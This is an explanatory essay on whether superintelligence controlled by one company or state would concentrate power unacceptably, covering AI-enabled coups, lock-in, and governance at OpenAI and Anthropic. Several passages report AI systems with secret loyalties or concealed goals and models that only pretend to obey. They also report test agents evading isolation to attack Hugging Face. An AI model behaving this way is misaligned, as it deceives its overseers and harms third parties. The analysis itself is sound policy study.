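# Would superintelligence controlled by one company or state be an unacceptable concentration of power?

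## How could control of superintelligence turn into power over everyone else?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of mental work. This is a higher standard than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do roughly all the mental work people do. No superintelligence exists as of late 2026, but several companies are openly trying to build it.

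Much of the research on superintelligent systems concerns alignment, the task of making an AI system reliably do what its controller intends. The controller is the person, company or government whose instructions or values the system follows. Even if researchers succeed, an aligned system can serve a bad controller, or a well-meaning one whom nobody can remove. Solving alignment would therefore leave open the political question of whether any single company or state should hold such a system.

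Nobody today is close to holding that much power. Rose Hadshar points out, in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem for a careers-advice nonprofit, that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns even 1%. So anyone who worries about a single controller has to explain how it would get from there to dominance. Writers on the subject describe two ways, which can combine. A developer might pull so far ahead in technology that nobody could resist it. Or a leader might use AI to do the work of the soldiers, officials and employees whose cooperation every ruler has needed so far. (People could also lose their influence with no seizure of power, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, a process that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe.)

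### From a lead to a singleton

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out the argument about pulling ahead. He calls a lead, technological or otherwise, a "decisive strategic advantage" if it is large enough to allow complete world domination. The lead required depends on the opposition. Technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now (EA Forum, 2020). Bostrom also uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be a dictator, a world government or an AI, and it could intervene in everything or in very little.

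Bostrom's argument depends on how fast AI improves. Once AI does the research that improves AI, better systems produce still better systems, and capability may rise very fast in an intelligence explosion. If the rise to superintelligence takes days or weeks, a rival a few months behind will not have begun that rise when the leader finishes. If it takes decades, several projects will advance together, with none far ahead. Bostrom thinks either outcome is possible at speeds in between. A leader that did finish months early could use that time to stop the other projects, which would result in a singleton.

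A state with an advantage may not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group post about Bostrom's book, one reader thought that a few bombs and quick resupply would have been enough to do so. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its army, land and industry in 1941 and 1942. Bostrom attributes American restraint partly to risk aversion, since a government does not gamble on even odds of hegemony or ruin. Risk aversion is less of a restraint when the odds of success are better.

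### What three months could be worth

Suppose one AI developer is three months ahead of another, and each developer's research speeds up tenfold once AI can take it over. In the three months before the second developer reaches that point, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in thirty months at the old, human pace. The gap stops growing when the second developer also speeds up, but it does not close. The leader's systems stay thirty months of human-paced research ahead, although the second developer is still only three months behind on the calendar.

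The gain is just the calendar lead multiplied by the speed-up, and the assumptions behind it matter more than the arithmetic. The speed-up starts all at once and stays constant. Nothing leaks. Neither chips nor experiments run short. Changing any one of these changes the answer a great deal:

- If the speed-up itself doubles each month, from ten to twenty to forty, the leader gains seventy months.
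- If half of all research time goes on experiments that AI cannot hurry, a tenfold speed-up of the other half makes the whole less than twice as fast. The leader gains about five and a half months.
- If a spy carries the leader's original research system to the second developer after one month, the gap is ten months. If the leader publishes its newest system as an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can run and alter), most of the gap goes.

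The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra makes the same argument without giving a figure. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, sees a good chance that a company a few months ahead at the critical time would soon have AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's. Police forces and armies might then have to rely on the company's own AI to protect them from it. Or the company could keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons.

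The leading companies are close enough for the example to be realistic. Cotra puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of each other over the last couple of years. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in the weekly AI news review *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of overall capability and trailed it by three points on another.

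The tenfold speed-up remains uncertain. In June 2026, Cotra treated the critical time as still to come and thought the size of the gap would depend heavily on how fast capabilities rose once that time arrived. In November, Mowshowitz wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might appear within a year if trends continued, but also that they might not.

Neither forecast supplies a multiplier. It would be a mistake to plug ten into the example as if somebody had measured it.

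### Would rivals hold the leader back?

Many people reject Bostrom's picture because they expect progress to be gradual. They think no project can out-invent the rest of the world combined. They expect technology to spread by trade and theft, and they think the leader will always have rivals that are only slightly weaker and will band together against it.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave figures for this in the discussion of Grace's post. A team with a billion-dollar budget could raise its productivity a thousandfold and still be smaller than the world's militaries. A ten-thousandfold rise would give it a modest share of world output. But Christiano allowed that if AI research suddenly became the most important resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% of them. He thought this unlikely, especially if people saw it coming. Without rapid change,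 he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

In the best-known reply, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) grants that the future will look like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, but argues that one project could still win. He claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest nation could have beaten the entire world of thirty years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade, and Germany's forces of 1939 would have overwhelmed everyone in 1910. If a thirty-year lead was enough then, a lead of 3 years should be enough when change is 10 times faster, and 0.3 years when it is 100 times faster.

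A project can get far ahead by hoarding innovations, even if it doesn't out-invent everyone else. Every project can use what others publish as well as what it keeps secret, so the one with the most secret innovations leads. Suppose the world publishes 100 innovations a year, the leader hoards 12 and the runner-up hoards 10. After three years the leader is six innovations ahead, though it has made only about a tenth of the total. If innovations also speed up further innovation, the gap widens faster. Kokotajlo does not expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research does, because the people and institutions doing the leaking stay the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, but its bomb still came four years after the American one.

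This is a good answer to the claim about out-inventing the world, but it is less convincing about coalitions. Kokotajlo argues that AI progress depends on a few gifted people talking face to face, which a coalition would find harder to pool than trade. If chips matter more than conversation, rivals could badly damage the leader's project by cutting off its supply. He adds that a successful coalition is just another project, and might get the decisive advantage itself. That may be true, but a dozen governments that must agree with each other are not the single controller people fear. Kokotajlo suspects, however, that only a few people would run even a broad coalition's project.

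By his yardstick, today's gaps also seem too small. If the world moves 100 times faster than it did during the Industrial Revolution, a three-month lead equals 25 years, short of his thirty. At 10 times faster, it equals two and a half. Kokotajlo sketches a scenario in which a six-month lead equals 15 to 150 years, but that requires a pace 30 to 300 times faster. He offered the argument as an analogy and said he was not very confident in it. He estimated a 30% or greater chance that a single project or AI would be able to take a decisive advantage, whether or not it did so.

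### Ruling without other people's cooperation

Grace argued that even if the United States could have used its nuclear monopoly to dominate the world, no small group inside the country could easily have done so. Using the bombs required crews and their officers, who answered to an elected government.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could illegitimately seize state power by using advanced AI in place of human supporters. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. Its premise is that even dictators now need many people. Armies need soldiers, ministries need civil servants and economies need workers, and any of them can refuse, strike or defect. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to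 do the same.

Dictators face a trade-off between loyalty and competence that political scientists know well. As Gunitsky (2026) explains in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the general who wins wars is also best placed to stage a coup, so dictators promote mediocre people and their states govern badly. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier see two ways out of this trade-off with AI. Autocrats could use it to watch subordinates more closely or to replace them.

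Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three things that would make a coup easier. One is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Leaders have to work to win and keep the loyalty of human soldiers, but developers could train an AI system to put one person's orders first. The researchers do not think this would happen by default, since there would be pressure to make military and government systems obey the law. But heads of state have real authority over armies, and it is hard to specify what an AI system should do when an order seems to conflict with the law. In wartime, that choice would get less scrutiny. AI systems would not need to make up the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other troops stayed out of it.

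Another danger is secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. According to the paper, the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company, especially once AI does most of the development and few humans see how it is done. A system with a hidden loyalty could then pass it on to its successors. Researchers have already trained models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, though in 2025 the deception was crude and easy to find. Detection will improve too, according to the paper, but auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing.

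The remaining factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems, for example in weapons design, hacking or political strategy. People could keep each other in check if everyone had such systems, but Forethought expects access to narrow because training costs are rising, governments may merge projects for security, and companies will hold back dangerous abilities from the public and even from most of their staff. A chief executive could demand an exemption from those restrictions. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Faster research would widen this lead over the public, as well as leads between companies. If research ran ten times faster, a three-month delay would put insiders ahead by thirty months of progress at today's pace.

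These factors reinforce one another. Someone with sole access to the best AI can use it to hide a secret loyalty, or to work out how to get loyal systems into the army. If the country that leads in AI had an overwhelming advantage over all the others, a coup there could also give its leaders power well beyond the country's borders, combining the two routes to dominance.

The argument about human cooperation is based on a long record of how coups succeed and fail. The rest is a forecast that assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. The scenarios involving open and secret loyalties also assume that armies and governments have handed much of their work to AI. Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the forecast can't be checked against past cases.

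### Could such rule last?

Dictatorships have always ended, whether because the ruler died, the heirs fell out, the army changed sides or a neighbour invaded. Several writers think that advanced AI would make lock-in possible for the first time, meaning that one group's values or rule would become extremely hard to reverse.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue its aims for millions of years, provided it was strong enough at the start that no outside power could overthrow it. Digital information can survive indefinitely if somebody keeps copies and corrects the errors, so a ruler could preserve a detailed record of what they wanted, even in the form of an AI system that later officials consult in disputes. Other AI systems could enforce its answers without ageing or drifting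 from their instructions. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), argues against the common assumption that the effects of anything done now will eventually fade. AI-run institutions and rulers who no longer die of old age would remove much of what made such effects fade in the past.

The proviso about outside powers matters because a coup in one country does not produce lock-in while other countries can still resist it. This argument therefore depends on Bostrom's as well. Lock-in could also fail if the rulers fell out with each other or changed their minds. Their AI might not be loyal either. Forethought notes that a coup staged with systems that only pretend to obey might succeed until those systems took power themselves.

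Some scholars of today's autocracies are fairly hopeful that ordinary people could resist. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein (2026) finds that AI helps governments repress people but also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) see inherent weaknesses in AI as a tool of repression. Gunitsky retells a fable by Stanisław Lem in which a paranoid king merges himself with his whole capital so that no one is left to betray him, but his own dreams then plot against him.

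This is decent evidence that present-day AI has not made autocrats secure, but it carries over poorly to superintelligence. The activists Feldstein describes can use AI too, and the regimes they oppose still depend on human officials. A ruler with exclusive access to far stronger systems would face neither difficulty. Resistance and bargaining are both easier before anyone has such access. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that some remedies, such as agreements to share power after AGI, are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion begins.

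### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 26 November 2026), which has the most detailed recent estimates, gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and researchers solve alignment. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would put the chance at 11–12%, plus any chance of the same outcome if either assumption fails.

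More than half of that risk involves heads of government. In one of the two most likely routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of the world's democracies in AI. In the other, the elected leader of a democracy allies with a leading AI company. Routes that involve a company leader alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which could see the danger and has the means to act.

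Nonplus is a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong. The piece comes from the newsletter of Forethought, which also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, so it is not an independent check on that work. The ranges are wide, and the numbers rest largely on one person's judgement. Nonplus describes them as a mix of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are finer-grained gut estimates. The ordering of the routes probably deserves more weight than the 23%, because it depends on a claim that people can examine now, that a government would notice a company becoming too powerful and would be able to stop it.

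## Could a company that controlled superintelligence be held in check?

OpenAI's founders argued about this in 2017, when it was still a small nonprofit laboratory. They had concluded that AGI would cost billions of dollars and that they needed a for-profit company to raise the money. Elon Musk, one of the founders, wanted to own a majority of its shares and be its chief executive. On 20 September two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, sent Musk and Sam Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that Musk's terms gave him a path to absolute control over AGI. Because OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", they thought it would be a mistake to build a company that would let Musk become a dictator.

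Musk had presented his control as temporary. A week earlier he had proposed a board that would grow to perhaps sixteen people, where his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. But each new director would have needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two of Musk's appointees could have blocked the growth that was supposed to dilute his power. Sutskever and Brockman expected him to keep control, whatever he intended at the time. They also disagreed with Musk that their greatest power was their ability to leave, because they thought a company on track to AGI would matter far more than any individual.

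They had doubts about Altman too. They credited him with standing his ground against Musk, but couldn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked how AGI connected to his political goals. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. OpenAI (2024) selected and published these emails while Musk was suing it, so they are not a neutral record.

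OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019. In 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, accusing them of breaking a commitment to keep the laboratory a nonprofit. He wanted $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust and an end to the for-profit structure. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland took two hours to reject his claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jurors found only that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and the judge agreed, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal.

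### What OpenAI has promised

In its 2018 Charter, which is still in force, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for everyone's benefit, and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead.

In a newer statement, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, and that OpenAI wants the second. He says the company will resist the technology's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few", mainly by giving as many people as possible access to AI. He adds that democratic processes, and not just AI laboratories, should settle the key decisions, but he doesn't name a body that could overrule OpenAI.

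The clause in OpenAI's Charter restricts how the company may use its power. Wide access is a weaker safeguard, because a company can sell a good model to everybody while keeping a much better one for itself.

In August 2026 Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a few companies or people would end up controlling AI. He thought this could happen because people frightened of AI escaping human control would give up a lot of liberty for safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, took this as a dig at Dario Amodei, the chief executive of rival Anthropic, though Altman did not name him. The warning is reasonable whoever it was aimed at, and it also applies to Altman's company, OpenAI, which keeps its most powerful models closed.

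### Boards and trustees

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. It was legally entitled to do so and owed nothing to investors. But nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, changed sides. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

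The board said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Fortune (2023) relayed a Reuters report that several researchers had warned the board about a possible breakthrough, but the directors never publicly gave this as their reason for firing him. Outsiders had no way to judge whether the directors were right. Musk had been right that the ability to leave gave employees power, but they used it to protect the chief executive from the board that was meant to supervise him.

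In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The change removed a cap on investors' profits, which would have limited how much they could receive if OpenAI became exceptionally powerful. State officials obtained concessions in exchange for not objecting. The California Attorney General (2025) required the directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not financial interests, on safety and security issues. OpenAI's nonprofit still appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model.

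The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested delays to two models and met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, welcomed this but doubted the committee's independence. Every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. The coalition found no evidence that the committee had any staff of its own.

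It also pointed to an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. About 1,200 AI agents that the company had meant to keep isolated from one another during tests found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. The company took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack. OpenAI later slowed its training and added safeguards, but it has not disclosed whether the committee knew of the earlier warnings.

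Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, set up a different arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it describes as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees would at first choose one of five directors and eventually three, a majority. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing that November, confirms that the trustees can now elect and remove a majority of the board.

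People who bought shares in Anthropic's listing gained almost no control. The seven co-founders jointly hold one share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and public shareholders divide the rest. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that this share lapses only when fewer than three founders remain in the group that holds it. If the founders in that group cannot reach a majority on how to vote the share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders.

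The trustees may also have less power than they appear to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule them. If so, Anthropic's rules formally allow something close to the revolt that brought Altman back. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its four current members are the head of a health charity, the head of a security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and a Harvard physicist.

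Companies can also drop their promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it gave up its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety cited that decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's position is that slowing down will do no good unless the whole industry does it. That may be true, but it means that whether Anthropic slows down depends a good deal on its competitors.

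Amodei himself is uneasy about this. Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that he said in a podcast interview that power was concentrating in AI companies "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that there was some randomness in who ended up leading them. He and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but this would do little to reduce their control. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote.

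### Could a government step in?

None of these arrangements was made for a company with the power of a state. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note that Forethought labels as closer to work in progress, makes this its main point about companies. By default, the people in charge of the project that builds an AGI would decide what it obeys. If an intelligence explosion then gave the project a decisive strategic advantage, those people would in effect govern the world.

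A company's AGI might obey the chief executive, which would probably mean autocracy. If it followed the company's formal rules instead, the chief executive could still outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if the rules held, the largest shareholders would be in charge, and they are a small part of society. Democracies have long experience of controlling political power, but corporate governance was neither designed nor tested for that purpose. OpenAI's crisis supports the argument because, even without superintelligence, a chief executive defeated a board that had the law on its side.

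A government can also take over a company by force. Forethought expects a government to do so if a private project gets close to this kind of power, and would prefer the government to lead the project from the start rather than take over in haste. Forethought holds these conclusions weakly. It claims only that the danger of a project becoming a world government is a reason for public leadership, and leaves open whether other considerations outweigh that reason.

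The government has to act in time, though. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal points out that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do. The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. If the police and the army come to depend on one company's AI, as Cotra fears, they may no longer be able to take that company over. It is therefore risky to wait for proof that a company has become too powerful.

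For now, the US government can put heavy pressure on an AI company, as its dispute with Anthropic shows. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its AI, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, even as Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran. Segal sees this as an apparent attempt to punish the company and intimidate others.

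Courts have disagreed about designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September 2026 an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

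The government's side has some merit, because in a democracy elected leaders rather than suppliers decide how the army fights, and a company that could alter the army's AI at will would be dangerous. But Anthropic was objecting to uses that would make a government less dependent on human soldiers and officials. If companies cannot attach any conditions, a leader who wants to misuse AI faces one fewer obstacle. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's post, thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Nationalisation would solve the problem of the company by moving its power to the executive branch, where presidents and their appointees might decide in detail what the most advanced models are trained to do.

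The government has also tried persuasion. In September 2026 leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord, and Reuters reported in December that six of them had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord may prove useful, but the companies can withdraw from it.

### Is today's market power the real problem?

Antitrust scholars worry that concentrated private economic power already threatens democracy, as the law professor Tim Wu argues in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018). Much about the AI industry supports this view. Google, for example, builds models that compete with Anthropic's and also owns part of Anthropic.

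Some critics add that talk of superintelligence makes the problem worse. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, observes that the loudest warnings come from the people building the systems. By talking about a hypothetical catastrophe, they present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment, little regulation and decisions by a few people. Meanwhile, the public hears less about the algorithms that dictate warehouse workers' movements. O'Sullivan finds the same bias in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which mentioned labour, competition and civil rights but placed its strongest obligations on developers of the largest models.

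The 2017 emails support O'Sullivan on one point, that people who believe they are saving the world from a tyrant can convince themselves that they should have a great deal of power. Musk, Sutskever and Brockman all feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, might create an AGI dictatorship, but the plan they were negotiating would have given Musk control.

But an executive's motive for making a claim doesn't settle whether it is true. Forethought and Cotra do not argue for trusting the companies, and their proposals would place tighter limits on them. The two concerns also compete less than O'Sullivan suggests. A company that already has a dominant share of computing, data and customers is better placed to dominate with superintelligence, so competition policy now could help with both.

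Antitrust law would not be enough by itself. American law forbids companies to win or keep a monopoly by unfair means, but it allows them to win one by having a better product, which is how a company with superintelligence might do it. Antitrust cases are also slow. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the court did not rule that Google had broken the law until August 2024. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might need only months to win a monopoly.

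### Rules for the models themselves

Cotra is interested in two rules that would act faster. One would require AI companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally. The other would require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training the models otherwise.

The rule about sales would remove much of the insiders' head start, but outsiders would still have less power. The company would decide how much computing power to keep for itself, and a developer running a million copies of a model could do far more than a customer running a thousand.

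Cotra's rule could also put dangerous systems on the market. Not For Private Gain says that OpenAI classed its Astra model as having critical hacking capabilities and was adding safeguards before releasing it. Under the rule, a company in that position would have to sell the model before the safeguards were ready or stop using it, even to find flaws in its own defences. Regulators would also have to define "use", because a company could claim that tests, like those in which agents attacked Hugging Face, did not count.

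Training models to obey the law would make it harder for an executive to turn them against the government. But it would also give whoever controls the law a workforce that never refuses a lawful order. Even then, a company with superintelligence could do a lot of damage legally, for instance by out-lobbying everyone else.

Anthropic has tried a broader rule. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants its models to think and behave. Under it, Claude should not help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Claude is meant to refuse, as soldiers and officials sometimes have. To judge legitimacy, it should consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process, acting openly, and remaining accountable to courts, elections or a free press. Changing the law would therefore not automatically win a ruler Claude's help.

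However, the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company trains others for specialised uses. Under the constitution, Claude is also meant not to resist retraining or shutdown, even if Anthropic is guilty of extreme misconduct. This is sensible because a model that fought its developers whenever it thought they were doing wrong would be dangerous if it judged badly. But it also means that if Claude refused an executive's orders, the executive could have it retrained.

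Cotra says that a third party would have to verify compliance with either of her rules, and the same is true of Anthropic's. An inspector would need to know which models were running on the company's chips, how the company had trained them, and whether they were the same models it had submitted for inspection. Even then, behavioural tests might miss a secret loyalty. The Hugging Face attack suggests how hard verification would be. OpenAI had software for monitoring its models' reasoning but did not run it on the tests involved in the attack, so an outsider would have no monitoring records to check.

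It is not obvious who should inspect the company. Auditors paid by the company have a reason to please it. Part-time directors lack the staff to do it. A government can demand access, but it could use what it learned to take control of the models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to accept evaluators who work inside the company, and that is probably the best starting point. They would need access to the models Anthropic keeps for its own use, protection from dismissal by the company, and the right to take their findings to legislators and courts as well as the executive branch.

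## Is a single controller justified if the alternative is worse?

Even someone who accepts every criticism of companies and presidents might see a democracy's monopoly on superintelligence as the lesser evil if a dictatorship would otherwise build it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known version of this case in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He concludes that the United States must win the race to superintelligence and that its government should run the project.

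### The case for an American lead

Aschenbrenner first argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive in war as the American-led coalition's technology was in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the coalition barely matched it in numbers. But the coalition's technology was, by his estimate, 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. With superintelligence, billions of automated scientists could do decades of weapons research in a few years. He expects the resulting advantage to be enough to defeat even a nuclear power. Better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

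He also thinks China can compete. Its chips deliver a third to a half as much performance for the money, but in a decade it added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he expects power to limit the largest data centres more than chips do. American companies have better algorithms, but their security is so weak that China could steal those algorithms, or even steal a finished model and start its own intelligence explosion.

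A dictator who developed superintelligence first could rule without limit, with robot police that would never mutiny and AI that could check every citizen for disloyalty. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are and isn't simply assuming that American values are better. He therefore wants a society that can keep experimenting and correcting its mistakes.

His last step is about safety. He argues that a country with a two-year lead could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure it could control its systems, but a country with a two-month lead would not dare. He thinks a treaty would be too unstable, because a country that cheated could gain a decisive advantage within months. (Cold War treaties left each side with thousands of warheads, so cheating gained little.) He therefore wants America to get far ahead and offer its rivals a deal once they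 can see that they have lost. America would share the peaceful benefits of AI and promise not to interfere in its rivals' affairs, and they would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous AI.

### What has happened since

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. It also called for long-term government contracts for leading AI companies.

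No such project had formed by May 2026, when *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compared Aschenbrenner's forecasts with events. Most of his technical forecasts had been accurate, including a shortage of power for data centres, but the political ones had mostly been wrong. He had expected the government to absorb the leading laboratories by 2027 or 2028, but they were still competing private companies. President Trump's Genesis Mission order of November 2025 used the language of the Manhattan Project, but it directed national laboratories to work on AI for science. A month later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

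The claim that China can compete looks right. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones able to build models at or near the frontier. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts America's research lead at a few months, far short of the two years Aschenbrenner wanted. Aschenbrenner's claims about decisive weapons and permanent dictatorship remain forecasts.

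### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would get ahead in AI together. It would use its military superiority to pressure other countries and offer a share in AI's benefits to those that cooperated. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, welcomed the plan as a way to help the Chinese people achieve democratic reforms. China's rulers would have more reason to resist it than Aschenbrenner's plan, because Aschenbrenner would promise to leave them alone.

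Amodei does not think AI parity between the United States and China would be safe. In a 2025 essay quoted in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025), he argues that China could still pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he adds that a stable balance between countries would not help people living under an AI-equipped dictatorship, since they would have no powerful AI of their own. This is a serious objection to accepting a balance of power as good enough.

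By September 2026, Amodei wanted to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for independent evaluators inside companies, then common limits among democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. But he would not let American companies slow down by more than their lead over China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states "must not" build AI first, and wants both talks with China and controls on chip exports.

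Parrack thinks the United States can manage this because it has about nine times China's computing power. Extra computing power speeds up research less than proportionately, so a leading American company with 3.5 times as much as a Chinese rival might do research only 1.9 times as fast. It could still keep pace after giving up much of its computing power, which could then run AI in the economy and the armed forces. If China had one unit of computing power and America nine, and each used half a unit for research, America would have 8.5 units left and China half a unit, a ratio of 17 to 1.

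Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of the safety movement's concrete demands at perhaps 1–2%. This estimate weakens the claim that any caution would let China win. However, it assumes that China cannot steal the results, and Parrack warns that the leading laboratories are not on course to keep out a determined state.

Amodei also has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, objects that the head of a technology company should not make diplomatic recommendations, especially ones that inflame relations with the country America most needs to work with on safety. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America cannot simply stop, but asks what a lead in AI means. China might have better robots and more factories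 while America has the better model, and building an army of drones takes factories, minerals and trained engineers as well as a model.

### Would the winner stay a democracy?

The United States could lose its democracy even if it built superintelligence first. An obedient robot army, which Aschenbrenner fears in a dictator's hands, would serve an elected leader just as well, and nonplus estimates that heads of government account for more than half the risk of extreme power concentration.

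He answers that American checks and balances have lasted for more than two hundred years, while OpenAI's special governance collapsed the first time anyone tested it. Dubach replies that people who trust old institutions should be wary of rushing to put such a powerful technology under one chain of command. The two-hundred-year record is also a weak guide to how a government would behave after replacing the officials and soldiers who could refuse its orders.

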